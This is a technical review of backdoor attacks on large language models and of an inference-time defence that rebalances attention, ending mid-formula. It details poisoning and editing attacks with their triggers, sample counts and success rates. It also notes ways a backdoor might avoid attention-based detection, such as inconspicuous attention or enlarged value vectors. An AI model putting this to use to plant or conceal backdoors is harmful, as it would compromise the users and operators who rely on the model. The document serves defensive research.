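# Suppressing backdoors in large language models by rebalancing attention at inference

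## Backdoors, attention, and what an operator can change without retraining

A backdoor in a large language model is behaviour that somebody plants before the model is deployed and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests don't find the backdoor. Most defences either retrain the model, which changes its weights (the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned), or add extra prompts and runs. No-update defences leave the weights as they are. Some of them rebalance attention, the step that sets how strongly each earlier word affects the processing of the current one, so that the trigger loses its effect. Fan, Zhang and colleagues posted one such method, TIGS, in *Defusing the Trigger* in April 2026 and later revised it as TIARA, the Tail-Risk-Informed Attention Rebalancing Approach.

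### What a backdoor looks like

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it to continue English text in English unless a certain phrase appeared, in which case it switched to German. They then counted how often it switched after the phrase, how often it stayed in English without the phrase, and how often it stayed in English after a similar phrase. The backdoored models did well on all three measures, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

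The same team also asked how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Earlier work had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look safer than they are. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the figure of 250 may not carry over to a subtler backdoor in a much bigger model. However, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger,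 the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

Backdoor triggers take many forms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists the string "cf" in front of a film review, an added sentence, a reordered clause, a question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English, and full stops changed to exclamation marks. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues) uses the position of tokens as the trigger and leaves the text unchanged. A filter that searches prompts for odd words therefore catches only some triggers, which is one reason to look inside the model instead.

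### Four routes into a model

Fan and colleagues test their defence against four attacks, which differ in where the attacker interferes.

The BadEdit attack plants a backdoor by altering a small part of a finished model's weights, and it needs only 15 examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *BadEdit* that the attack succeeds on close to 100% of triggered inputs, does little damage to other tasks, and leaves a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning. They assume an attacker who downloads a clean model, tampers with it, and uploads it to a public platform as a good general-purpose model. The first version of the TIARA work used the word "mnemonics" as the trigger for this attack.

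Attackers plant a virtual prompt injection (VPI) during instruction tuning, the stage of training that uses example instructions and good responses to teach a model to follow requests. The trigger can be a whole topic. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made a model respond to questions about Joe Biden as though the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1% of the tuning data, raised the share of negative responses on that topic from 0% to 40%. The attack affects honest users who typed nothing unusual. For their own tests, Fan and colleagues chose a style scenario, such as a request to respond as a pirate.

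BadChain makes a model insert a false step into its reasoning when a trigger is present, so that the final answer is wrong in the way the attacker chose. In one example from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the final answer is the correct figure multiplied by 2.1. The original attack plants the false step in worked examples inside the prompt and needs no access to the weights. It succeeded on GPT-4 in 97.0% of cases on average over six sets of problems. The model itself is clean, so this is strictly an attack on the prompt. In the first version of their paper, Fan and colleagues describe poisoned reasoning traces making up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which puts the fault in the weights. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the original prompt attack, although both attacks are called BadChain.

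*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before it does anything else. A trigger such as "truck" would catch American users but miss British users, who write "lorry". The attack therefore makes many different words lead to one hidden trigger inside the model, so blocking one word leaves the others working. Its success rates were near 100% on the four models tested.

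### How attention works

A language model holds one vector for each token position and refines those vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, several attention heads work side by side. Each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on. To find how relevant position *j* is to position *i*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key and divides it by the square root of their length *d*:

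$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output for position *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The sums stop at *i* because, in a model that generates text from left to right, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. An attention row is the list of weights for one position in one head.

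The table shows the calculation of the row for "door" in a made-up input of four tokens: a start marker, "paint", "the" and "door". For simplicity, each value is a single number instead of a long vector.

| Position | Score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 3 | 20.1 | 0.644 | 0 | 0 |
| paint | 1 | 2.7 | 0.087 | 2 | 0.174 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 |
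| door | 2 | 7.4 | 0.237 | 4 | 0.948 |
| Sum | | 31.2 | 1.000 | | 1.154 |

If a trigger word with a score of 6 and a value of 10 replaces "paint", its attention weight is 0.934, the start marker's is 0.047, and "the" and "door" share the rest. The output becomes 9.41, nearly all of it from the trigger. Because the softmax is exponential, a position that scores a few points higher than the others gets most of the attention in the row. An operator who flattened the row would reduce the trigger's contribution without changing any of the model's trained parameters.

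Llama-3-8B, the main test model in the first version of the TIARA work, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. A 512-token prompt therefore produces more than half a million attention rows, and a backdoor may disturb only a few of them.

During prefill, the model computes the attention rows for all prompt positions in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token adds one row per head. The model stores the prompt's keys and values and reuses them throughout decode to avoid recomputing them. In every layer after the first, these keys and values depend on attention in the layers below. A change to attention during prefill therefore still affects the answer, even if the operator doesn't change attention during decode.

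### Why healthy models stare at punctuation

In the example above, the start marker realistically received 64% of the attention with no backdoor involved. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, and any defence that treats concentrated attention as suspicious has to account for it.

This happens partly because the attention weights in a row must sum to one, so a head that has nothing useful to fetch for a position still has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself, so no other token changes its representation. Heads then learn during training to send surplus attention there, whatever the text is about. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) adds that this helps by limiting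 how much each attention layer blends positions together, since too much blending would wash out the differences between them.

On this account, attending to a sink has almost no effect. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of the first token in models that handle images and text, cites work that takes this view, but also cites newer work in which the sink carries structured, global information that shapes the output. If the newer work is right, an operator who moves attention away from the start marker may lose some of that information.

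Fan and colleagues handle sinks by dividing positions into structural and content positions. Structural positions hold start markers, other special markers, blanks and punctuation, while content positions hold words and pieces of words. A set's attention mass is the sum of the weights that a row gives to its positions. In the table, the structural mass is 0.644 and the content mass is 0.356. TIARA scores a row for concentration within its content positions only, so a heavy start marker does not by itself get a row flagged. The division suits a trigger word that pulls attention away from a separator, a pattern that Lyu (2025) illustrates in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. It looks less suited to the exclamation-mark trigger in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, because the score excludes punctuation.

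### The operator's position

The operator is whoever runs the model on machines they control. They obtained the weights from a third party, or tuned them on data that nobody fully checked. They do not know whether the model has a backdoor. If it does, they do not know the trigger or the target, which is the behaviour the attacker wants. They have white-box access to the forward pass, the computation from input to output with the weights fixed, so they can read the attention rows as the model computes them and overwrite them before it continues.

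Fan and colleagues assume that such an operator cannot retrain. The usual reason is cost, but this reason is weaker for a small model. In the first version of the paper, three methods that repair weights took about 0.8 to 4.2 hours on Llama-3-8B. The trusted data those methods need may be harder to get than the computing time, and someone has to test the altered model again afterwards. Ordinary tuning on the operator's own data does not reliably remove a backdoor. BadEdit backdoors survived it, and when Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor faded only slowly.

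Someone who reaches the model only through an API cannot use the method, because the attention rows exist only on the provider's machines and the API offers no way to change them. Such a user can still rewrite prompts, compare several answers, or ask the provider to install the defence. Asking helps little if the provider planted the backdoor, as in the scenario behind EmbedX, where a malicious provider offers a customised model both as a download and as a service. In that case, only people who download the model can defend themselves without having to trust the provider.

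Even when used properly, rebalancing attention leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, so the backdoor works again whenever the operator switches the defence off.

### What "without clean data" can mean

Papers on backdoor defence often claim that a method works without clean data, meaning examples known to be free of poison. The phrase can mean any of three quite different requirements.

Weight repair trains the model on clean examples. The repair methods in the first version's comparison used from about 100 to about 10,000 examples, and the repaired model would learn from any poisoned ones among them. Defences that don't update the weights need no training examples.

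A defence that flags unusually concentrated attention needs a threshold for what counts as unusual. An operator can set it before deployment by running the model on a batch of clean calibration prompts, which are not needed afterwards. The prompts don't need reference answers, but they do need to be free of the trigger, which is hard to guarantee when the trigger is unknown. A rare string is unlikely to appear in them by chance, but a topic such as a well-known politician easily could.

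Defences that compare each new input with trusted examples at test time need clean reference data for as long as the model is in use. The operator has to store those examples, keep them relevant to what users currently ask, and run extra computation on every request. Defences that place trusted demonstrations before each prompt have much the same requirements.

TIARA shows how unclear it can be whether a method needs clean data. The first version claimed to need no clean calibration data, and it ran with the same settings on every model. But Fan and colleagues had fixed those settings on one model, and their tests of the main settings measured accuracy on clean problems, so clean data had been used before any operator applied the method. The revised version uses clean calibration prompts to set its thresholds and does not consult them afterwards. It needs no clean data to repair weights or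 to make comparisons at test time.

### Three quantities to weigh

An operator considering such a defence has to weigh how well it stops the attack against how it affects normal answers and how much it slows the service.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that yield the target behaviour}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

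The target behaviour depends on the task. In the first version, an attack on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, succeeded only if the model gave the exact wrong number that the attacker had chosen. On UltraChat, a set of conversational requests, the response had to contain the attacker's text or a marker of the planted style. On HH-RLHF, which concerns helpful and harmless conduct, the model had to comply with a harmful request, and a response counted as compliant if it contained no standard refusal phrases. These rules are strict and repeatable, but a low ASR can make a defence look more effective than it is. If the trigger leads the model to give some other wrong number, the attack counts as a failure even though the user still gets a wrong answer.

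Clean-task degradation is the quality that the defence costs on inputs without a trigger. With *Q* for the score on such inputs:

$$\text{degradation} = Q_{\text{undefended}} - Q_{\text{defended}}$$

A model that solves 82% of clean problems alone and 80% with the defence has lost two percentage points. This loss is easy to measure in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. For open-ended requests, the first version converted the response and a clean reference response into vectors and measured their similarity. Fan and colleagues call that a coarse proxy, and small differences in it mean little. Clean performance still has to be measured, because a defence that wrecked the model completely would also bring ASR close to zero.

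Relative latency is the time a request takes with the defence, divided by the time it takes without:

$$\text{relative latency} = \frac{T_{\text{defended}}}{T_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Authors often report only the excess, so a ratio of 1.20 becomes an overhead of 20%. The overhead depends on the test conditions. For the first version, Fan and colleagues used 512-token contexts, one request at a time, on a single A100 graphics processor. They warn that serving software that handles many requests together may change the ratio, so an operator with a busy service needs to time the defence on its own traffic.

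## Checking whether a backdoor shows up in attention

Rebalancing attention can stop a backdoor only if the trigger works through attention. An operator therefore needs to know whether attention looks unusual when a trigger works, and whether the unusual attention helps cause the bad behaviour. There is good evidence that attention looks unusual, at least for the attacks researchers have tried. Whether it helps cause the behaviour is harder to settle, because changing attention stops attacks in experiments, but other parts of the model seem to hold most of the backdoor.

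### Early evidence from BERT

The first evidence came from BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once and is often used to sort texts into categories. Lyu trained 1,375 BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative, and put a backdoor in about half of them. The backdoored models gave the wrong label when a review contained a trigger such as "entirely".

Lyu counted a head as focused if, in enough sentences, a large share of positions gave their highest weight to the same token. One such head focused on "brilliant" in a clean review, but on "entirely" after Lyu inserted the trigger. Lyu calls this shift attention focus drifting. At least one of the heads that normally focus on punctuation and special markers drifted in 80–93% of the backdoored models, depending on the collection of reviews, and in at most 1% of the clean models. Attention in the backdoored models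 looked normal when the input had no trigger.

Only a minority of heads drifted. In the models trained on film reviews, an average of at most about 26 of 96 heads drifted, most of them in the last three layers. Averaging over all heads would have hidden much of the effect, which is one reason later methods look at the most extreme heads.

To test whether the drift caused the errors, Lyu disabled every drifting head, blocked the connection that carries information around each one, and ran the triggered reviews again. Accuracy rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The backdoors had worked on 97–100% of these reviews before, so most still got the wrong label, even though the test removed more than attention. These figures support calling the drift only a partial cause of the errors, though Lyu describes it as the main one.

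Lyu also tried strengthening the drift instead of removing it, by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded some heads for attending to the trigger. Combining this term with ten existing attacks generally made them more successful, and poisoning 1% of the training data could be enough. Drawing attention to the trigger therefore helps an attacker, even if a backdoor can partly work without it.

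### Triggers that worked and triggers that failed

Fan and colleagues took their main measurements on Llama-3-8B, which writes answers and so differs greatly from BERT models that choose between two labels. They used GSM8K mathematics problems and the four attacks described earlier. They gave each attention row a concentration score, which is higher when the row spreads its attention less evenly over content positions. A head's tail risk is the average of its few highest scores. For each prompt, they recorded the highest tail risk of any head in the layers they monitored.

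The median was 1.52 on clean inputs, 2.09 on triggered inputs where the attack failed, and 6.91 on triggered inputs where it worked.

Failed triggers score close to clean inputs, so high tail risk goes with the activation of the backdoor, and the trigger text alone does not produce it. This comparison matters because a trigger is often an odd word or style, and odd text might concentrate attention in a healthy model too. If that explained the high scores, failed triggers would score about as high as successful ones, since both groups contain the trigger.

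Fan and colleagues summarise the separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3-8B it was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93), so the failed trigger scored higher in about one pair in eleven. On the other two model families it was 0.84 and 0.88. These figures only compare triggered inputs, so they don't measure how often a clean prompt would score as high as a successful trigger, which determines how many false alarms an operator would get.

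Few triggers fail because the attacks are strong. Without a defence, the attacks succeed on 97.8% of triggered inputs on average, so about 22 in 1,000 fail. For BadEdit, the attack that edits a finished model's weights, 8 in 1,000 fail. Fan and colleagues give the four attacks equal weight, so a few BadEdit failures can count as much as a larger number from another attack. The confidence interval reflects variation among the inputs they tested, but it doesn't cover the possibility that failures of a weaker or different backdoor would look different.

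The label "failed" may also be too broad. If the revised version kept the first version's exact-number rule for GSM8K, the failed group includes inputs on which the backdoor partly activated and produced some other wrong answer. Such inputs would probably raise the group's scores, so the true separation would be somewhat better than the AUROC suggests.

The pattern also held for each of the four attacks, even though they use quite different triggers. The highest concentration score in a prompt was 5.42 to 7.15 higher for successful triggers than for clean inputs, and 4.55 to 6.28 higher than for failed triggers.

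These medians are better compared with one another than with scores from an operator's own prompts, because the maximum score depends on the number of content positions and the base of the logarithm. A row that puts all its content attention on one position gets the maximum score, which is the logarithm of the number of content positions. For 512 positions, the maximum is 6.2 with natural logarithms and 9 with base 2, so a median of 6.91 would be impossible with natural logarithms but easy to reach with base 2.

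A backdoor can also make many attention heads attend to the prompt in similar ways, even if no single token takes nearly all the attention. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this sign in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, and their defence is known as HeadAlign. They planted backdoors in Llama 2 with three attacks and compared how different heads attended to the prompt while the model wrote its answer. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. The cut-off for the most similar 1% of head pairs was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs, depending on the attack, and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered inputs. They attribute this to the trigger being the simplest cue to the planted answer, so that many heads that normally pick up different features all attend to it.

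One of the three attacks uses a sentence structure as its trigger. Jin and colleagues point out that such triggers spread attention over many tokens, so a defence that looks for a single dominant token can miss them. TIARA's score can also detect attention spread over several tokens. A row that spreads its attention evenly over 10 of 500 content positions still scores 3.9 with natural logarithms, compared with 6.2 for a row that puts all its attention on one position. A long trigger should therefore raise TIARA's scores less, but the increase may still be detectable.

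### Changing attention to see whether the attack stops

So far, most of this evidence is correlational. A working backdoor might disturb attention only as a side effect, in which case smoothing the attention would not weaken the attack. Several teams have tested this by changing attention while the model runs.

In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoored vision transformer that recognized handwritten digits. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They took 100 images on which the attack had worked and set all attention to the trigger's positions to zero, after which only 3 attacks still worked. When they removed attention to the other positions, one at a time, an average of 99.3 still worked. Before the change, the average attention weight on the trigger's positions was 0.71.

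This test is less conclusive than its results make it seem. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so removing all attention to a trigger is almost the same as deleting the trigger. That should stop nearly any backdoor, even one that needs only an ordinary amount of attention. The comparison may also be uneven, because the trigger could cover several positions, while attention to the other positions was removed one position at a time.

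A fairer test leaves the trigger readable and removes only its excess share of attention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, which introduces a defence called CleanSight. When a trigger was present in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, attention shifted from the user's text to the parts of the image that held the trigger.

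Zhang and colleagues then mixed the answer's attention to the image with increasing proportions of a uniform distribution. The attack success rate fell quickly as the attention became flatter, whereas distorting the pixels barely reduced it. With completely flat attention, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image and received the same share of attention as every other part. The trigger evidently needed more than an equal share for the attack to work. Complete flattening prevents the model from focusing on any part of the image, so it is more useful as a test of cause than as a defence.

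Removing only some of the image positions may not stop an attack. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues removed 90% of them at random, and the attacks still succeeded in 99–100% of cases. Either a few surviving trigger positions were enough, or information from the trigger had already spread to other positions in earlier layers.

Both of these tests used images. For text-only models, the best evidence is a control experiment by Fan and colleagues. They changed the same number of attention rows by the same total amount each time, and varied only which rows they changed.

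| Rows rewritten | ASR, average of four attacks | ASR, BadEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| Rows with low tail risk | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Random rows | 61.4% | 71.3% |
| Rows with high tail risk | 10.6% | 8.4% |

Disturbing random rows weakens the attacks, so part of the benefit comes from disruption in general. But rewriting the high-risk rows stopped far more attacks, even though the amount of disruption was equal in all three cases, so those rows evidently carry something the backdoor needs. The experiment doesn't show that the concentrated attention in them always falls on the trigger, because the score measures only how concentrated a row's attention is, not where it falls.

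### Backdoors stored outside attention

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) seems to contradict these results. In each layer of a language model, attention is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Li and Kim planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then undid the weight changes from the poisoned training in one kind of component at a time. The backdoors still worked after they undid the changes to attention, but disappeared after they undid the changes to the MLPs.

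The MLPs also held the backdoor redundantly. To remove it, Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, wherever in the model those layers were. The backdoor also still worked after they shuffled the changes among layers. But when they undid the attention changes as well, 4 to 6 layers were enough. They suggest that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour. They guess that attention amplifies the trigger's signal, which would explain why fewer layers were enough.

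These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the researchers changed different things. Li and Kim restored the poisoned attention weights to their earlier values, but the model went on using attention as before. Weng, Zhang, Fan and their colleagues changed the attention itself. An MLP processes one position at a time, so if the trigger is near the start of a prompt, attention still has to carry its influence to the position where the model writes the answer. Clean attention weights can do that, and Li and Kim note that a clean attention module can recognise a trigger.

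Poisoned MLPs can also distort attention without any change to the attention weights, because each head computes its scores from vectors that the MLPs in lower layers have already altered. Similarly, in most of the CleanSight experiments, the attacker changed only the adapter, which converts image features into tokens for the language model. The language model's own weights were clean, but its attention still shifted to the trigger.

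A defence that works only on attention could therefore fail in two ways. Many MLP layers can each set off the planted behaviour, so a small amount of trigger information that gets past the defence may be enough. And if attention only amplifies the signal, some backdoors may work with ordinary levels of attention, which TIARA would miss because it acts only on abnormal concentration. This second possibility could be tested by measuring tail risk in Li and Kim's model after undoing the attention changes, since the backdoor still works there. High tail risk would mean TIARA could still detect something abnormal and intervene, while low tail risk would mean it misses a working backdoor.

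*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty. It examines triggers that switch the output language in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German.

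Lasnier and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the trigger's effect. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, using ordinary French or German text in place of English text. From these tests they listed the ten most influential heads for the trigger and the ten for normal language choice. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, which is far more than chance would produce. The trigger seems to work largely through heads that the model already uses to choose its language.

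Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences which search for abnormal internal activity can miss some backdoors. Their results don't prove this for TIARA, because the team measured what the heads output and not how concentrated the attention rows were, and an ordinary head can still produce an unusual row. But if the Latin words produce much the same attention as a page of French would, a concentration score won't detect them.

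The overlap also makes smoothing riskier. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, whether or not a trigger was present. They found no such effect for French in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon was trained on so much French that it is close to the default language. TIARA modifies rows for one input at a time and leaves the heads in place, so any damage should mainly affect prompts with high scores. A harmless prompt that scores high could still get a worse answer.

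It is unclear how far the Gaperon result extends, because the model can already switch to French, while a harmful backdoor may need its own mechanism. Fan and colleagues' measurements are weak evidence about backdoors introduced during pretraining, since their attacks all enter the model afterward.

### What an operator can check without knowing the trigger

An operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot sort inputs into clean, failed and successful groups. Monitoring ordinary traffic doesn't help much either, because backdoored models can have normal attention on clean inputs, as Lyu's did. The operator should therefore expect low tail risk over thousands of ordinary prompts whether or not the model is backdoored. A prompt with an unusually high score deserves a closer look, but the operator can't tell from the score alone whether a trigger caused it.

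One option is to search for the trigger. Lyu built a detector, AttenTD, that inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time into 80 clean reviews. It keeps words that flip the labels of 90% of the reviews, combines promising words into phrases, and checks whether attention shifts to them. It classified 94–97% of the BERT models correctly as clean or backdoored. However, Lyu had chosen the triggers from a similar list of neutral words, so the search had a good chance of finding them. A real attacker may use a rare string, a style or a topic that isn't on any such list. A model that writes free text has no label to flip, so the operator would have to look for jumps in tail risk or changes in the answers. With the same words and number of test prompts, this would take about 440,000 runs.

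Planting a backdoor is more informative. The operator fine-tunes a copy of the model to show a harmless behaviour after a chosen trigger, then measures tail risk on clean prompts, triggers that work and triggers that fail. This takes some training, which Fan and colleagues assume the operator cannot do to the deployed model. But the copy is only for testing, so it needn't be good enough to serve users.

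Li and Kim made copies of this kind to find which weights a repair should reset. By default they used six copies of the suspect model, each with a different trigger and behaviour, and paired each one with a twin tuned on the same clean examples without the poison. An operator who measures attention should make the twins too, because fine-tuning can change attention by itself. Comparing each copy with its twin separates that change from the effect of the backdoor.

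At least one of the planted triggers should be something other than a rare word, such as a topic or a style. It also helps to train one backdoor weakly, so that it works perhaps half the time. This produces many cases where the trigger fails, which Fan and colleagues' strong attacks could not provide. The operator can then repeat the equal-budget test from the table above. If rewriting high-risk rows stops the planted attack much more often than rewriting random rows, concentrated attention matters for that backdoor in that model. If the attack works while tail risk stays low, TIARA is unlikely to stop backdoors of that kind.

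Even after a good result, the operator doesn't know whether the original model has a backdoor, because any backdoor that was already there is present in both twins and largely cancels out when the operator compares them. The backdoor that the operator planted with a short round of fine-tuning could also show up clearly in attention while an attacker's does not. An attacker could have planted theirs during pretraining, where it may have come to rely on ordinary heads, or could have trained the model to keep its attention inconspicuous.

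## Scoring attention for abnormal concentration

The equal-budget experiment depended on telling high-risk attention rows from the rest, which TIARA does using only the current prompt. It scores each row for concentration, finds the heads with unusually high scores, and gives every row a strength that sets how much the defence will change it. Checking the formulas by hand reveals several published numbers that an operator should not copy.

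### Leaving out start markers and punctuation

TIARA first drops the structural positions from each row. Fan and colleagues count a position as structural if its token decodes to nothing but blanks and punctuation. The rule covers Unicode punctuation and the raw bytes that some tokenizers split rare characters into. TIARA skips rows with no content positions.

Without this mask, healthy attention sinks would dominate the scores. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks grow stronger as models get larger or train on longer contexts, so the mask should matter more for models larger than those tested here. Punctuation also draws extra attention, but less than the first token does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation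 Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that tokens at clause and line boundaries get 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. Most of the mask's benefit therefore probably comes from removing the first token.

The rule classifies tokens by their text, but a sink can depend on position. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the only sink in Llama-3-8B was the first token of the input, which in that test was the ordinary word "Summer". *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in most layers of Llama-2-7B, the initial tokens get much more attention than the others, however far away they are. If an operator's software leaves out the start marker, the first word of the prompt may become the sink. TIARA would then count that word as content, and rows throughout the model would score high on harmless prompts.

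A careless decoding step can cause the same fault. Some software prints special markers as names that contain letters, so a rule that looks only for blanks and punctuation would keep the start marker as content. Chat formats also put role names such as "user" between special markers. These names mark structure, but they stay in the content because they are ordinary words.

Fan and colleagues tested the mask on Llama-3-8B by removing it. They report macro ASR, the unweighted average over all combinations of attack and task.

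| Version of TIARA | Macro ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10.6% | 80.5% |
| Without the content mask | 12.2% | 77.8% |
| With a plain average over each head's rows | 13.8% | 79.5% |

Removing the mask costs 2.7 points of clean accuracy and only 1.6 points of ASR, so the mask mainly protects ordinary answers.

### Scoring a single row

TIARA next rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Within one head, let $a_{i,j}$ be the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the content positions available to *i*. The content mass $m_i$ and the content shares $p_{i,j}$ are:

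$$m_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_i} a_{i,j}, \qquad p_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}}{m_i}$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The concentration score is the highest entropy the row could have, which is the logarithm of its number of content positions $n_i$, minus the entropy it does have:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_i} p_{i,j} \log p_{i,j}, \qquad C_i = \log n_i - H_i$$

A perfectly even row scores 0, and the maximum score is $\log n_i$. A row spread evenly over one in every *w* content positions scores $\log w$.

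Take a made-up prompt with a start marker and four words, "Add these mnemonics numbers", where "mnemonics" is the trigger and each word is one token. The row for "numbers" might look like this:

| Position | Attention weight | Content share *p* | −*p* log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.30 | (dropped) | |
| Add | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.1016 |
| these | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.1016 |
| mnemonics | 0.63 | 0.900 | 0.0948 |
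| numbers | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.1350 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1 | 0.4330 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.43 and the highest possible entropy is log 4, or 1.39. The score is therefore about 0.95.

TIARA drops the start marker, so a harmless row that gives 0.90 to the marker and 0.025 to each word scores 0. If TIARA kept the marker, the harmless row would score 1.15 and look more suspicious than the row with the trigger, which would score 0.70.

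Rescaling makes the score independent of the content mass. If a head moves the same fraction of each word's attention to the start marker, the content shares and the score stay the same, so an attack can't lower its score by shifting attention to a sink in this way. But a head that puts 98% of its attention on the start marker and the other 2% on a single word also gets the maximum score, although that word may hardly affect the output.

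More generally, attention is an imperfect guide to what affects the output. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) compared four ways of ranking tokens by importance, by removing the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens from the computation and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking, because a token's effect also depends on the size of its value vector and on whether that vector points the same way as the layer's output. An attacker who can enlarge the trigger's value therefore needs less attention on the trigger to get the same effect. In the toy calculation with "paint" and "door", the trigger had a value of 10 and a weight of 0.934. With a value of 100, it would contribute more at a weight of only 0.1, and the row would look much less concentrated.

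Even so, entropy is a better signal than the size of the largest weights. In the first version, Fan and colleagues tried raw attention magnitude instead and got more false positives on structural tokens.

### Averaging the highest rows in each head

A 512-token prompt gives each head 512 rows, and a trigger may disturb only a handful of them. Suppose five rows score 5 and the other 507 score 0.5. The head's average is then 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of an undisturbed head. Tail risk avoids this by averaging only the *k* highest scores:

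$$R = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} C_i$$

With *k* = 5, the disturbed head in the example has a tail risk of 5 and the undisturbed head still has 0.5.

One or two naturally focused rows are enough to make a head look dangerous when *k* is very small, which makes clean answers worse, but ordinary rows dilute the trigger's effect when *k* is large. The first version uses *k* = 5, and the revised version searches values from 3 to 7 for each model family.

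Replacing the tail risk with a plain average raises macro ASR by 3.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1 point. The drop in accuracy could easily be noise, since one point is about 13 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, but the rise in ASR is clearer. The detector still stops most attacks with a plain average, so the tail risk improves a method that already works fairly well without it.

### Turning the scores into a strength

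Some layers normally have more focused heads than others, so a tail risk of 2 may be ordinary in one layer and odd in another. TIARA therefore also measures how far each head's tail risk lies from the average of its layer, in standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of tail risk over the heads in that layer for the current prompt. The problem with the alternative, profiling each head in advance and storing what is normal for it, is that the same head can behave differently on different inputs. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which looked for ways to speed up long prompts, found that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct could have almost zero entropy throughout one input but not another.

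A head gate then combines $Z$ and $R$. It uses the sigmoid function $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero:

$$g_{\text{head}} = 1 - S\big(\eta_Z(\tau_Z - Z)\big) \cdot S\big(\eta_R(\tau_R - R)\big)$$

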